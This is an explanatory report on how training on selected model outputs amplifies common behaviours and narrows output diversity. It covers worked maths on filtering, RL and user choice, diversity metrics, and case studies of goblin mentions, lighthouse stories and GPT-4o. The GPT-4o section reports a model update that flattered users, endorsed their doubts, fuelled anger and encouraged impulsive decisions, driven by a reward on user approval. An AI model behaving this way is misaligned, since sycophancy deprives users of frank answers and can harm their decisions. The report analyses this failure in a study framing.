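# Feedback Loops in Recorded Behaviour Data: How Training on Selected Outputs Amplifies Common Behaviours

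## How recorded behaviour becomes training data

Many AI systems learn from records of behaviour, often their own. For example, developers have a language model answer questions, keep the answers that pass a test and train the next version of the model on them. Similarly, a video site logs which recommendations its users clicked and trains its next recommender on the log. In both cases, software records what a system did, a score or a human choice selects some of the records, and developers train a model on the selection. That model then produces the next records, so a small advantage that a behaviour has in one round can compound over many.

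In this report, a trace is one recorded piece of behaviour, such as an answer, an agent's sequence of actions or a click. Selection means keeping some traces for training, or giving them more weight than others. A round is one cycle of producing traces, selecting among them and training on the result. The share of a behaviour is the fraction of a system's outputs that show it.

### The stages of training, in one example

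A language model can work out the price of twelve pens at three for £2 by writing a short Python program or by reasoning in sentences, and either method can give the right answer, £8. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Echo Chamber*. They trained small models from scratch on a known mixture of mathematical text, in which some collections held solutions as code and another held them in prose. Each collection had recognisable formatting, so the researchers could measure the share of each format throughout training.

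After that first stage, the model is a base model, trained only to predict text. Given the pens problem, it continues as its training text might have, sometimes with a program and sometimes with sentences, and its answer is often wrong. The later stages that turn it into an assistant or a reasoner are called post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example outputs. If the examples all solve the pens problem in prose, the model learns to write prose. Filtered fine-tuning, also known as rejection sampling or expert iteration, uses examples generated by the model itself. Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each training problem, discarded duplicates and wrong answers, and fine-tuned the base model on the rest. If 30 solutions to the pens problem remain and 20 of them are programs, two thirds of the training examples for that problem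 are programs, regardless of the share before filtering.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from solutions it generates during training, called rollouts, rather than from a fixed set of examples. Each rollout receives a numerical reward. In the maths experiment, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each rollout in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average. If a quarter of the rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training raises the probability of a correct rollout with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of a wrong one with a weight of 0.25.

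Many tasks have no answer to check against, so developers collect preference data instead. For example, a human or machine judge compares two correct solutions to the pens problem and picks the one in prose because it seems easier to follow. Developers can use these choices to train a scoring model, which supplies the reward for RL, or to train the language model directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO).

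Real systems use these stages in sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the openly documented Olmo 3 models stage by stage. In one line of these models, the base model went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning transcripts from two other models, then DPO on some 200,000 preference pairs, then RL on about 105,000 prompts. At every stage, a person or program decides which behaviour the model should be trained on more.

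### Four reasons for a growing share

Suppose that after several rounds the maths model writes code 90% of the time, up from 50%. The increase could have several different causes, which call for different remedies.

Attempts that use code may be correct more often than attempts in prose. Suppose half of all attempts use code, and code reaches the right answer 60% of the time against 40% for prose. Then 60% of the correct solutions use code, and if the data is filtered for correctness, so does 60% of the next model's training data. Developers may want this increase, since the model gets more problems right.

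A behaviour can also become more common simply because it is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the standard RL objective of maximising average reward. A model tries its common solutions more often, so the update to each outcome is its advantage over the average reward multiplied by its current probability. If a model's outputs are 60% code and 20% prose, both always correct, and 20% nonsense, code and prose beat the average reward by the same margin. But code receives three times the total update, so its lead over prose grows while the nonsense disappears. Sinha and colleagues make the stronger claim that equally rewarded outcomes must collapse onto one, but their equation does not quite support this. If every outcome earns the same reward, none beats the average, so their probabilities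 stay the same unless chance shifts them. The theory is also idealised, assuming exact updates and a model that simply picks from a list of outcomes.

Filtered fine-tuning has no such multiplier. In the same example, it would remove the nonsense and keep code and prose at three to one. However, the judge can still favour common responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that human annotators tend to prefer responses that base models consider more probable, even when the responses are equally correct.

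A behaviour's share of the data can also grow because the log holds only what the system showed. For example, a homework site might display one solution per problem and record whether the pupil marks it as helpful. When the site displays code, pupils cannot approve the prose solution it held back, so the log fills with approved programs and contains no evidence for or against prose. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes this feedback loop in a ranking system. The system promoted items that drew easy clicks, the clicks fed the next training cycle, and the content became more sensational and repetitive while the click rate rose. This is one practitioner's recollection, without figures.

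Chance can also remove a rare behaviour. Suppose a model solves problems equally well in prose and in code, but uses prose only 2% of the time. The probability that 64 sampled solutions to a problem include no prose is 0.98 to the power of 64, or about 27%. The next model then has no prose solution to that problem to imitate. Chance can also make a rare behaviour more common, but once its share reaches zero, further rounds of the loop cannot restore it.

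These causes can act together, and a behaviour's final share alone is not enough to identify which one was responsible. Zhao and colleagues compared two small models whose training mixtures differed only in the amount of one code format. Both models initially wrote mostly in that format. In one run, RL shifted the model to a rival code format that had started at 28%. In the other, the initially common format took over even though it was the less accurate of the two, and overall accuracy suffered.

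### Why good scores can hide narrowing

A test scores each answer separately, so the average reward depends on the quality of the individual answers and not on how they relate to each other. For example, sixteen correct answers to the pens problem, eight in Python and eight in prose, have an average reward of 1. If eight more correct Python programs replaced the prose answers, the average would still be 1, but a pupil who cannot read Python would have no useful answers.

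The same thing happens in real models. Karouzos and colleagues had a language model compare stories from the base Olmo 3 model with stories from its fully post-trained versions, and the post-trained versions won more than 97% of the comparisons. But for a given prompt, sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the post-trained versions. Each comparison used only one story from each model, so the similarity among the post-trained stories could not affect the result.

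Pandey simulates five weeks in which a system's outputs shrink from 20 categories to 3 while its accuracy stays between 0.86 and 0.88. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites this run as empirical data, but it should carry less weight than that because Pandey designed the simulation to hold accuracy at that level. The simulation shows that the number of categories can fall while accuracy stays steady, but not how often this happens.

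### Measuring variety

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, adopt an older scheme that divides variety into three parts: how many kinds a collection contains, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the kinds are from each other. No common measure captures all three well.

Shannon entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over a list of kinds, where *p* is each kind's share. An even split between code and prose gives 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 bits, and code alone gives 0. Someone has to choose the list of kinds first, and the formula ignores how different the kinds are from each other. One popular variant divides the entropy by its maximum for the number of kinds present, so it measures only evenness. In Pandey's simulation, this variant barely changed, from 0.979 to 0.973, when the number of categories fell from 20 to 8.

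Embeddings make it possible to measure variety without first listing the kinds of text. An embedding model converts each text into a series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The average distance between all pairs of texts can then be used as a measure of variety. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out that this average levels off quickly as the number of kinds grows. It is 0.5 for two equally common and completely dissimilar kinds, 0.95 for 20 and 0.975 for 40. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying the number, evenness or separation of the kinds one at a time. None of the measures responded to only one of these properties. On real sentences from Wikipedia, the average distance ranked the collections about half as well as it had on simulated data, and the researchers advise against using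 it. The results also depended on the embedding model, and with one built to capture writing style, the measures could not detect differences in meaning.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology, measures variety as an effective number of distinct items. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of *n* texts, where each text's similarity to itself is 1. Dividing the table by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1 and behave much like the shares of separate kinds of text. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). For sixteen answers, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they are completely dissimilar.

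The score is easy to read, but it depends on every judgement built into the similarity function. Eight programs and eight prose solutions score 2 if code and prose are treated as completely different, and 1.75 if their similarity is set at 0.5. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of building software by describing it to an AI, reports a variant of the score for 73 websites, which was 12.0 on full pages and 16.3 on the shallowest crop of the same pages. Sixteen completely different answers score 16 even if all of them are wrong, so Friedman and Dieng want the score paired with a measure of quality.

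The table below applies these measures to four sets of sixteen answers to the pens problem. Two answers count as identical if they are of the same kind and as completely dissimilar if they are not. Each wrong answer counts as its own kind.

| Set of answers | Correct | Entropy (bits) | Average distance | Vendi score | Vendi score, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 code, 4 prose, 8 different errors | 50% | 3.00 | 0.90 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
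| 8 code, 8 prose | 100% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 code, 1 prose | 100% | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 16 code | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By far the largest fall in the Vendi score, from 8 to 2, comes from removing errors and is not a problem. In the fall from 2 to 1, the model loses a good alternative. A single score for all outputs combines these two effects, so on tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measure variety twice, once over all the model's outputs and once over only the correct answers.

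Counts of distinct words can mislead in another way. In the story-writing test, one post-trained Olmo 3 model used a more varied vocabulary than its base model but wrote stories that were more alike. Its word-level index was 0.80, compared with 0.23 for the base model, while its average embedding distance was 0.20, compared with 0.54.

The last common measure, pass@k, is the fraction of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten has an 81% chance of solving it within sixteen independent tries. If training then limits the model to a single approach that fails on that problem, more tries rarely help. In one of the runs by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy on a single try rose during RL while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. But pass@k reflects variety only when it affects whether a problem is solved. All four sets in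 the table count as successes. On a standard set of school maths problems, every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested reached 94 to 97% at pass@16, although accuracy on a single try ranged from about 50% to 93%.

### Mode collapse, model collapse and homogenisation

Three terms for loss of variety sound alike, and writers sometimes use them interchangeably.

Mode collapse occurs when a single model's outputs concentrate on one or a few kinds although others would be acceptable, as when the maths model answers everything in code. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers fell into one cluster of meaning after post-training for alignment. Whether outputs are too concentrated depends on what they are compared with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse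 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines mode collapse as outputs that are more alike than those of the target the model should match, and reports that some models' outputs vary too much instead.

Model collapse is degradation over repeated rounds of training on model outputs, and it can happen without any selection. If the maths model is trained repeatedly on unfiltered solutions, each time using those from its latest version, it loses unusual methods first. According to the theory reviewed in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), the spread of what the model has learned shrinks towards zero when model outputs replace the real data in each round. Training is much more stable when the outputs are added to the real data instead.

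Homogenisation is growing similarity between systems or between people. If ten models each know only one method, but every model's method is different, each has undergone mode collapse but they are not homogenised. Models can also be alike without having collapsed, for example if all ten write half code and half prose. People can become more alike even as each benefits individually. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, stories written with AI assistance received higher ratings and resembled one another more.

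## Three documented cases of a habit being amplified

AI companies rarely publish their training data or the rewards they use, so outsiders can seldom trace a habit from one version of a model to the next. Three cases have enough public evidence to examine part of the process. OpenAI has explained why its models kept mentioning goblins and why one update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Two researchers have searched an open model's training data for the source of its many lighthouse stories.

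### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked for both words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) includes this example from a user: "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

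OpenAI did not find this alarming until GPT-5.4, a few months later, when the habit became much more noticeable. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, each with its own system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

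The prompt could explain some of this difference, since a model asked for playful language is likely to use playful metaphors. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, and OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. Comparing rollouts for the same task matters because some tasks earn higher rewards than others. If questions about fantasy novels were easy and also tended to produce goblins, a comparison across all tasks would link goblins to high rewards even if the word had no effect on the reward.

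The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to rollouts with creature words. Some retellings misreport this figure. The Deep Feed (2026), for example, wrote that the reward scored such outputs "76.2% more favorably". The figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage or the fraction of comparisons that creature words won. Suppose there are ten datasets of equal size, and creature words win 51% of comparisons in eight of them and 49% in the other two. Creature words then have an advantage in 80% of datasets but win only 50.6% of all comparisons. Even a small advantage can compound over many updates, though.

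The audit also does not show whether the reward depended on the word itself or on the playful style around it. Rescoring the same rollouts with "goblin" swapped for a plainer word would help settle this, but OpenAI does not report such a test. The habit would grow either way, because RL raises the probability of the whole rollout, including any goblins in it. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because if the reward is for the style, other creatures may replace the goblins once they are removed. OpenAI did find other creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

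### From one personality to the next model

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses generated with the Nerdy prompt, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 40 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they might rise from 1 to 4 without it. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

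Across released models, the increase was much less even. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% (about fortyfold) for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default. They fell for Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two releases rather than two points in one training run, so they do not contradict OpenAI's finding. But they suggest the habit was strongest under prompts that called for a similar tone.

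The habit could also pass from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which RL rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain goblins, and goblins become more common in the model's rollouts. Some of these rollouts are then used for SFT, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It does not say what fraction of the data these examples made up, or how many were rollouts from earlier models.

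OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 dropped. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Mother Jones reports.

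An instruction like this suppresses particular words without changing what the model has learned. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, a similar ban on the character names that models used most led them to overuse other names. A count by the marketing firm Graphite, reported in Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, suggests a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 used 99% fewer long dashes than Opus 5, but it wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people do. Graphite's head of AI said that the total number of tics stays about the same, though this is the company's own count and not a controlled study.

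### What OpenAI's explanation leaves open

GPT-5.5 could have picked up its habit of mentioning goblins from RL, from the reused examples or from both, and OpenAI does not separate the two. Training two copies of a model that differ only in whether their SFT data contains creature words could separate them. If both copies came to mention goblins equally often, the reused examples would not be needed to explain the habit. OpenAI instead removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if a later model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

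OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. An increase of 175% could mean going from one response in a million to 2.75 in a million, which few users would ever encounter, or from 1% of responses to 2.75%, which would be a noticeable habit.

A small outside test gives a rough upper limit. In the LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later*, the author asked five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. With no system prompt, only two of the fifty answers mentioned goblins, and none of GPT-5.5's ten did. The author took this and similar tests as evidence against RL from human feedback as the cause.

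Ten answers per model are too few to support that conclusion. A model that mentioned goblins in one answer in twenty would still have a 60% chance of not mentioning them in ten answers. The question was also about fantasy, whereas the habit showed up in metaphors about ovens and other ordinary things. The test does make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins in most conversations, but this is compatible with OpenAI's explanation.

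### Lighthouse keepers in an open model's data

The developers of Olmo 3 have published its training data, so researchers can count how often a habit appears in it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, began with the outputs of four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo. They gave each model five variations on the prompt "Write a story" and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model, 20,000 in total.

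Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. The researchers identified eleven especially common words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and professions such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. Elias was most common in Google's stories, Mara in OpenAI's and Elara in Olmo's. Anthropic's model gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

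Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021 and in the fiction in Olmo 3's training data, which they identified with a classifier. The table shows how often three of the words occurred per million words.

| Text | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pre-training data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
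| Stories by the Olmo model | 893 | 6,625 | 1,959 |

Word frequency in novels or web fiction cannot explain the pattern alone. The names are much more common in the post-training stories, but the model still used "Elara" about 60 times as often as those stories did, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contained any of the eleven words.

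The share rose across the stages of post-training, from 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. This would be consistent with preference training and RL strengthening a pattern that SFT introduces only weakly. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that these stages may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which are common in the post-training stories. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper would then be a safe choice. They leave this for future work. Judges' preference for familiar text is another possible cause.

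The DPO figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each pair. If the rejected stories contained as many lighthouses, there would be no particular reason to expect training on the pairs to make the model write more of them.

The 4% of training stories and the 88.3% of outputs are also hard to compare because the prompts differed. All the outputs answered a request for a story with no subject given, while many of the training stories were fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media. If the few training stories with similarly open prompts were about lighthouses, a model could imitate its data faithfully and still write about lighthouses whenever the user gave no subject. Measuring how much training amplified the habit would require comparing outputs with training stories that answered similar prompts.

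The count of 3,053 can include stories that have nothing to do with Elias or a lighthouse, because the eleven words include "mayor" and "baker". *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes the work as tracing the pattern back to its source documents. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because nobody removed the 3,053 stories and retrained the model to see whether the lighthouses disappeared.

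The study also does not follow one model through several rounds of training. About three quarters of the post-training stories come from collections derived from WildChat, a set of logged conversations with ChatGPT, so at least some of the habit may have come from other models' outputs rather than Olmo's own.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and had changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

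OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

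This could happen without any change in the main reward. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a quality score and a user-approval score. A frank answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 10% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer comes out ahead once approval has more than a third of the weight. OpenAI has not published the real scores or weights.

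OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial had liked it.

That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in a test that measures approval. The experts' doubts were more useful because they didn't come from user ratings.

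It is still uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that this was the first time the company had added a reward of this kind, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. The timing makes the new reward a plausible cause, but several other things changed in the same update, and OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It did not report any results for the same update without the thumbs data.

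### How much of the loop each case shows

| | Goblins | Lighthouse stories | Flattery in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected source of selection | Reward for a playful personality | Preference data and RL | User ratings combined with other changes |
| Model outputs reused as training examples | Yes, in unknown amounts | Probably, from other models | Not reported |
| Increase over several versions | Yes | Not studied | No, one update |
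| Suspected cause removed on its own | No | No | No |

Only the goblin case includes every part of the loop, from a reward that favoured the habit to a later model that showed it more strongly. Even here, the evidence that reused rollouts contributed is circumstantial.

The GPT-4o case shows that a reward can shift a model's behaviour within a single update, without training the model to imitate its own answers. If the update had stayed in place, users would have rated the more flattering answers, and those ratings could have shaped the next reward. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the case provides no evidence that the flattery would have grown over several rounds. Of the three cases, the lighthouse study has the most open data but the least information about the reward.

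The cases also differ in what users lost. An occasional goblin may do little harm, but a model that agrees with everyone no longer gives the frank answers some users need. The problem with the lighthouse stories is repetition, since any one of them may be good.

These three cases cannot show how common such amplification is, because they became public only after people noticed something odd. "Goblin" is easy to search for, and OpenAI included it in its first check only because a researcher had happened to see it. A growing preference for one style of argument or one way of solving a problem could not be found by searching for a single word.

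## How one round of training changes the shares of behaviours

OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in each release, but it did not say how much each step of training added to the count. A simple model of training helps with such questions. It starts with the shares of a few behaviours, applies one rule for selecting traces and one for learning from them, and calculates the shares after one round. The result depends mainly on whether a behaviour's share affects the size of its update or the reward it receives.

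The calculations below assume unlimited samples, so chance doesn't affect the results. For fine-tuning, they also assume that the model learns the exact shares in its training data, which is reasonable when data is plentiful. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that as the number of examples grows, the variety of a model's outputs approaches the variety of the examples, whether the model started out too uniform or too varied.

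### Filtering by success rate

Take a maths model that writes code in 60% of its attempts and prose in 40%. Code gives the right answer 90% of the time and prose 80%. Out of 100 attempts, 54 are correct programs and 32 are correct prose solutions, so code makes up 54 of the 86 solutions that pass the filter, or 63%. The general rule is:

new share = old share × success rate ÷ average success rate

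A behaviour's share therefore grows if it succeeds more often than the average, which is 86% here. The average cancels out when we compare two behaviours, so each round multiplies the ratio of code to prose by 90/80, or 1.125. The ratio starts at 1.5 and reaches 4.9 after 10 rounds and 15.8 after 20, which puts code at 83% and then 94%. Prose has nearly disappeared by then, but the model's average success rate has risen only from 86% to 89%.

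If code and prose succeed equally often, the split stays at 60/40 however many rounds follow. But a rare behaviour can become the more common one if it succeeds more often. If prose starts at 1% but succeeds 90% of the time against 80% for code, it overtakes code in the 40th round. If code succeeds only 60% of the time, prose overtakes it in the 12th round.

The rule also implies that each round raises the average success rate by the variance of the success rates divided by their average. In the first round of the 60/40 example, the variance is 0.0024, so the average rises by 0.0024/0.86, or about 0.3 percentage points. As the better method's share grows, the variance shrinks and the average rises more slowly.

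The 20-round calculation assumes that the success rates stay at 90% and 80%. This fits a model that gets new problems each round and learns which method to use without getting better at either. A model that trained repeatedly on the same problem and copied the filtered solutions perfectly would solve it every time after one round. Code and prose would then succeed equally often, so code's share would stay at 63%.

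The rule applies to each problem separately. If code works better for arithmetic and prose for proofs, a model that can tell these problems apart will learn to use each method where it works, and both will survive. Otherwise, it will move towards whichever method does better overall. The shares also depend on the details of the filter. Zhao and colleagues discarded duplicate solutions, so a program that the model wrote forty times counted only once. This puts behaviours that produce the same text repeatedly at a disadvantage.

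### Letting users pick a favourite

Many selections are softer than a pass/fail test. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows four images for each prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, so later models may train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

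In their model, every output *x* has a fixed reward *r*(*x*), which represents how much users like it. The user sees *K* outputs and picks each one with a probability proportional to e^*r*. If one image's e^*r* is three times another's, the user picks it three times out of four when choosing between the two. The next model trains only on the picks, so its shares are

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

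where *H*(*x*) is *K* times the probability that the user picks *x* from a set containing *x* and *K* − 1 random outputs of the current model. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, *H* cannot exceed *K*. With four images per prompt, no image can more than quadruple its share in one round.

Suppose half of a model's images are watercolours and half are photographs, and users prefer watercolours by three to one. After one round, watercolours make up 62.5% of the images if users choose between two, 69% if they choose among four, and close to 75% if they choose among very many. With many options, the average e^*r* of the rivals hardly varies from one set to the next, and the update becomes

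*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × e^*r*(*x*) ÷ average of e^*r*

This is the filter rule with e^*r* in place of the success rate. After *t* rounds, each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(*t* × *r*).

The same distribution appears in RL with a KL penalty, which charges a model for moving away from a reference model. The charge is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(*x*) log(π(*x*)/π_ref(*x*)), where π is the new model and π_ref the reference. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model favours outputs that the reference considers improbable. The distribution with the highest average reward minus penalty is

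π(*x*) ∝ π_ref(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)/β)

A fully completed RL run with a penalty coefficient β of 1/*t* is equivalent to *t* rounds of user choice. Ten rounds match a run with a coefficient of 0.1, and a hundred rounds match one with 0.01. Users who pick the images they like are therefore training the model as if by RL, with a penalty that weakens every round, although nobody calculates a reward.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the reward improves when users choose among only a few options. In each round, the average of e^*r* rises by at least

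(*K* − 1)/*K* × variance of e^*r* ÷ e^*r*\*

where *r*\* is the highest reward available. The average can never exceed e^*r*\*, so the gains have a finite total. The variance must therefore shrink to zero, since otherwise the gains would add up without limit. In the watercolour example with very many options, set e^*r* to 3 for watercolours and 1 for photographs. Over the first three rounds, the average goes from 2 to 2.5, 2.8 and 2.93, while the variance goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.36 and 0.14.

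The variance of the reward disappears, but outputs with the same reward can still differ. The loop converges to the starting model's distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. If watercolours and ink drawings tie for the highest reward and start at 6% and 2% of outputs, they end at 75% and 25%, and all other kinds of output disappear. Ferbach and colleagues warn that models retrained on curated web data will lose diversity in this way.

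How much they lose depends on how many outputs tie for the highest reward. Graded scores rarely tie, and over enough rounds an output with even a slightly higher score displaces the others. A pass/fail test gives every correct answer the same reward, so all of them can survive. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent any distribution, that it has some chance of producing a top-reward output at the start, and that training uses no reference data. Adding reference data changes the result.

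The reward itself may also be faulty. Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, selecting images by how confident a classifier was about each one. Repeated retraining amplified the classifier's biases.

### When common behaviours receive larger updates

In both loops so far, the next model copies the shares in the selected data. RL instead adjusts the model a little after each batch of rollouts, and a behaviour's current share can affect how much that share changes.

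The simplest case is a model with one adjustable score *z* for each behaviour, which chooses behaviour *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = e^*z*ᵢ ÷ Σ e^*z*ⱼ

This is known as a softmax policy. Its average reward is *r̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, and the slope of the average reward with respect to score *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). The plain policy gradient raises each score in proportion to its slope. Writing *a*ᵢ for the advantage *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, each score therefore changes at the rate *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. Since log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) equals *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ, the log of the ratio between two behaviours changes at the rate

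*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Suppose code has a share of 0.5 and prose 0.2, both are always correct, and the remaining 0.3 of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.7, so code and prose both have an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Each score rises at a rate equal to the share times the advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for code and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for prose. The gap between their scores therefore widens, even though both earn the same reward.

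A behaviour's frequency affects its growth in two ways. A common behaviour appears in more rollouts, so training raises its score more often, and each increase in score multiplies its share instead of adding a fixed amount. Fine-tuning on filtered data avoids this because training stops changing the scores once the model's shares match those in the data.

The natural gradient, a variant of the method, also avoids it. It measures the size of a step by the change in the output probabilities rather than in the scores. It does this by multiplying the slopes by the inverse of a matrix *F* with *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) on the diagonal and −*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ elsewhere. Because the advantages average to zero, multiplying *F* by the list of advantages gives *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. The inverse therefore turns *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ back into *a*ᵢ, and each score changes at the rate *a*ᵢ. The log ratio then changes at the rate *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, which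 equals *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ. This difference is zero for code and prose, so their ratio stays at five to two.

The table shows the results of both methods as the failures disappear. The plain gradient figures follow from e^(−*z*) for code minus e^(−*z*) for prose staying constant throughout training.

| Failures remaining | Plain gradient: code / prose | Natural gradient: code / prose |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% / 20% | 50% / 20% |
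| 9% | 73% / 18% | 65% / 26% |
| 2% | 86% / 12% | 70% / 28% |
| 1% | 90% / 9% | 71% / 28% |

Both methods remove the same errors, but only the plain gradient also removes a correct alternative.

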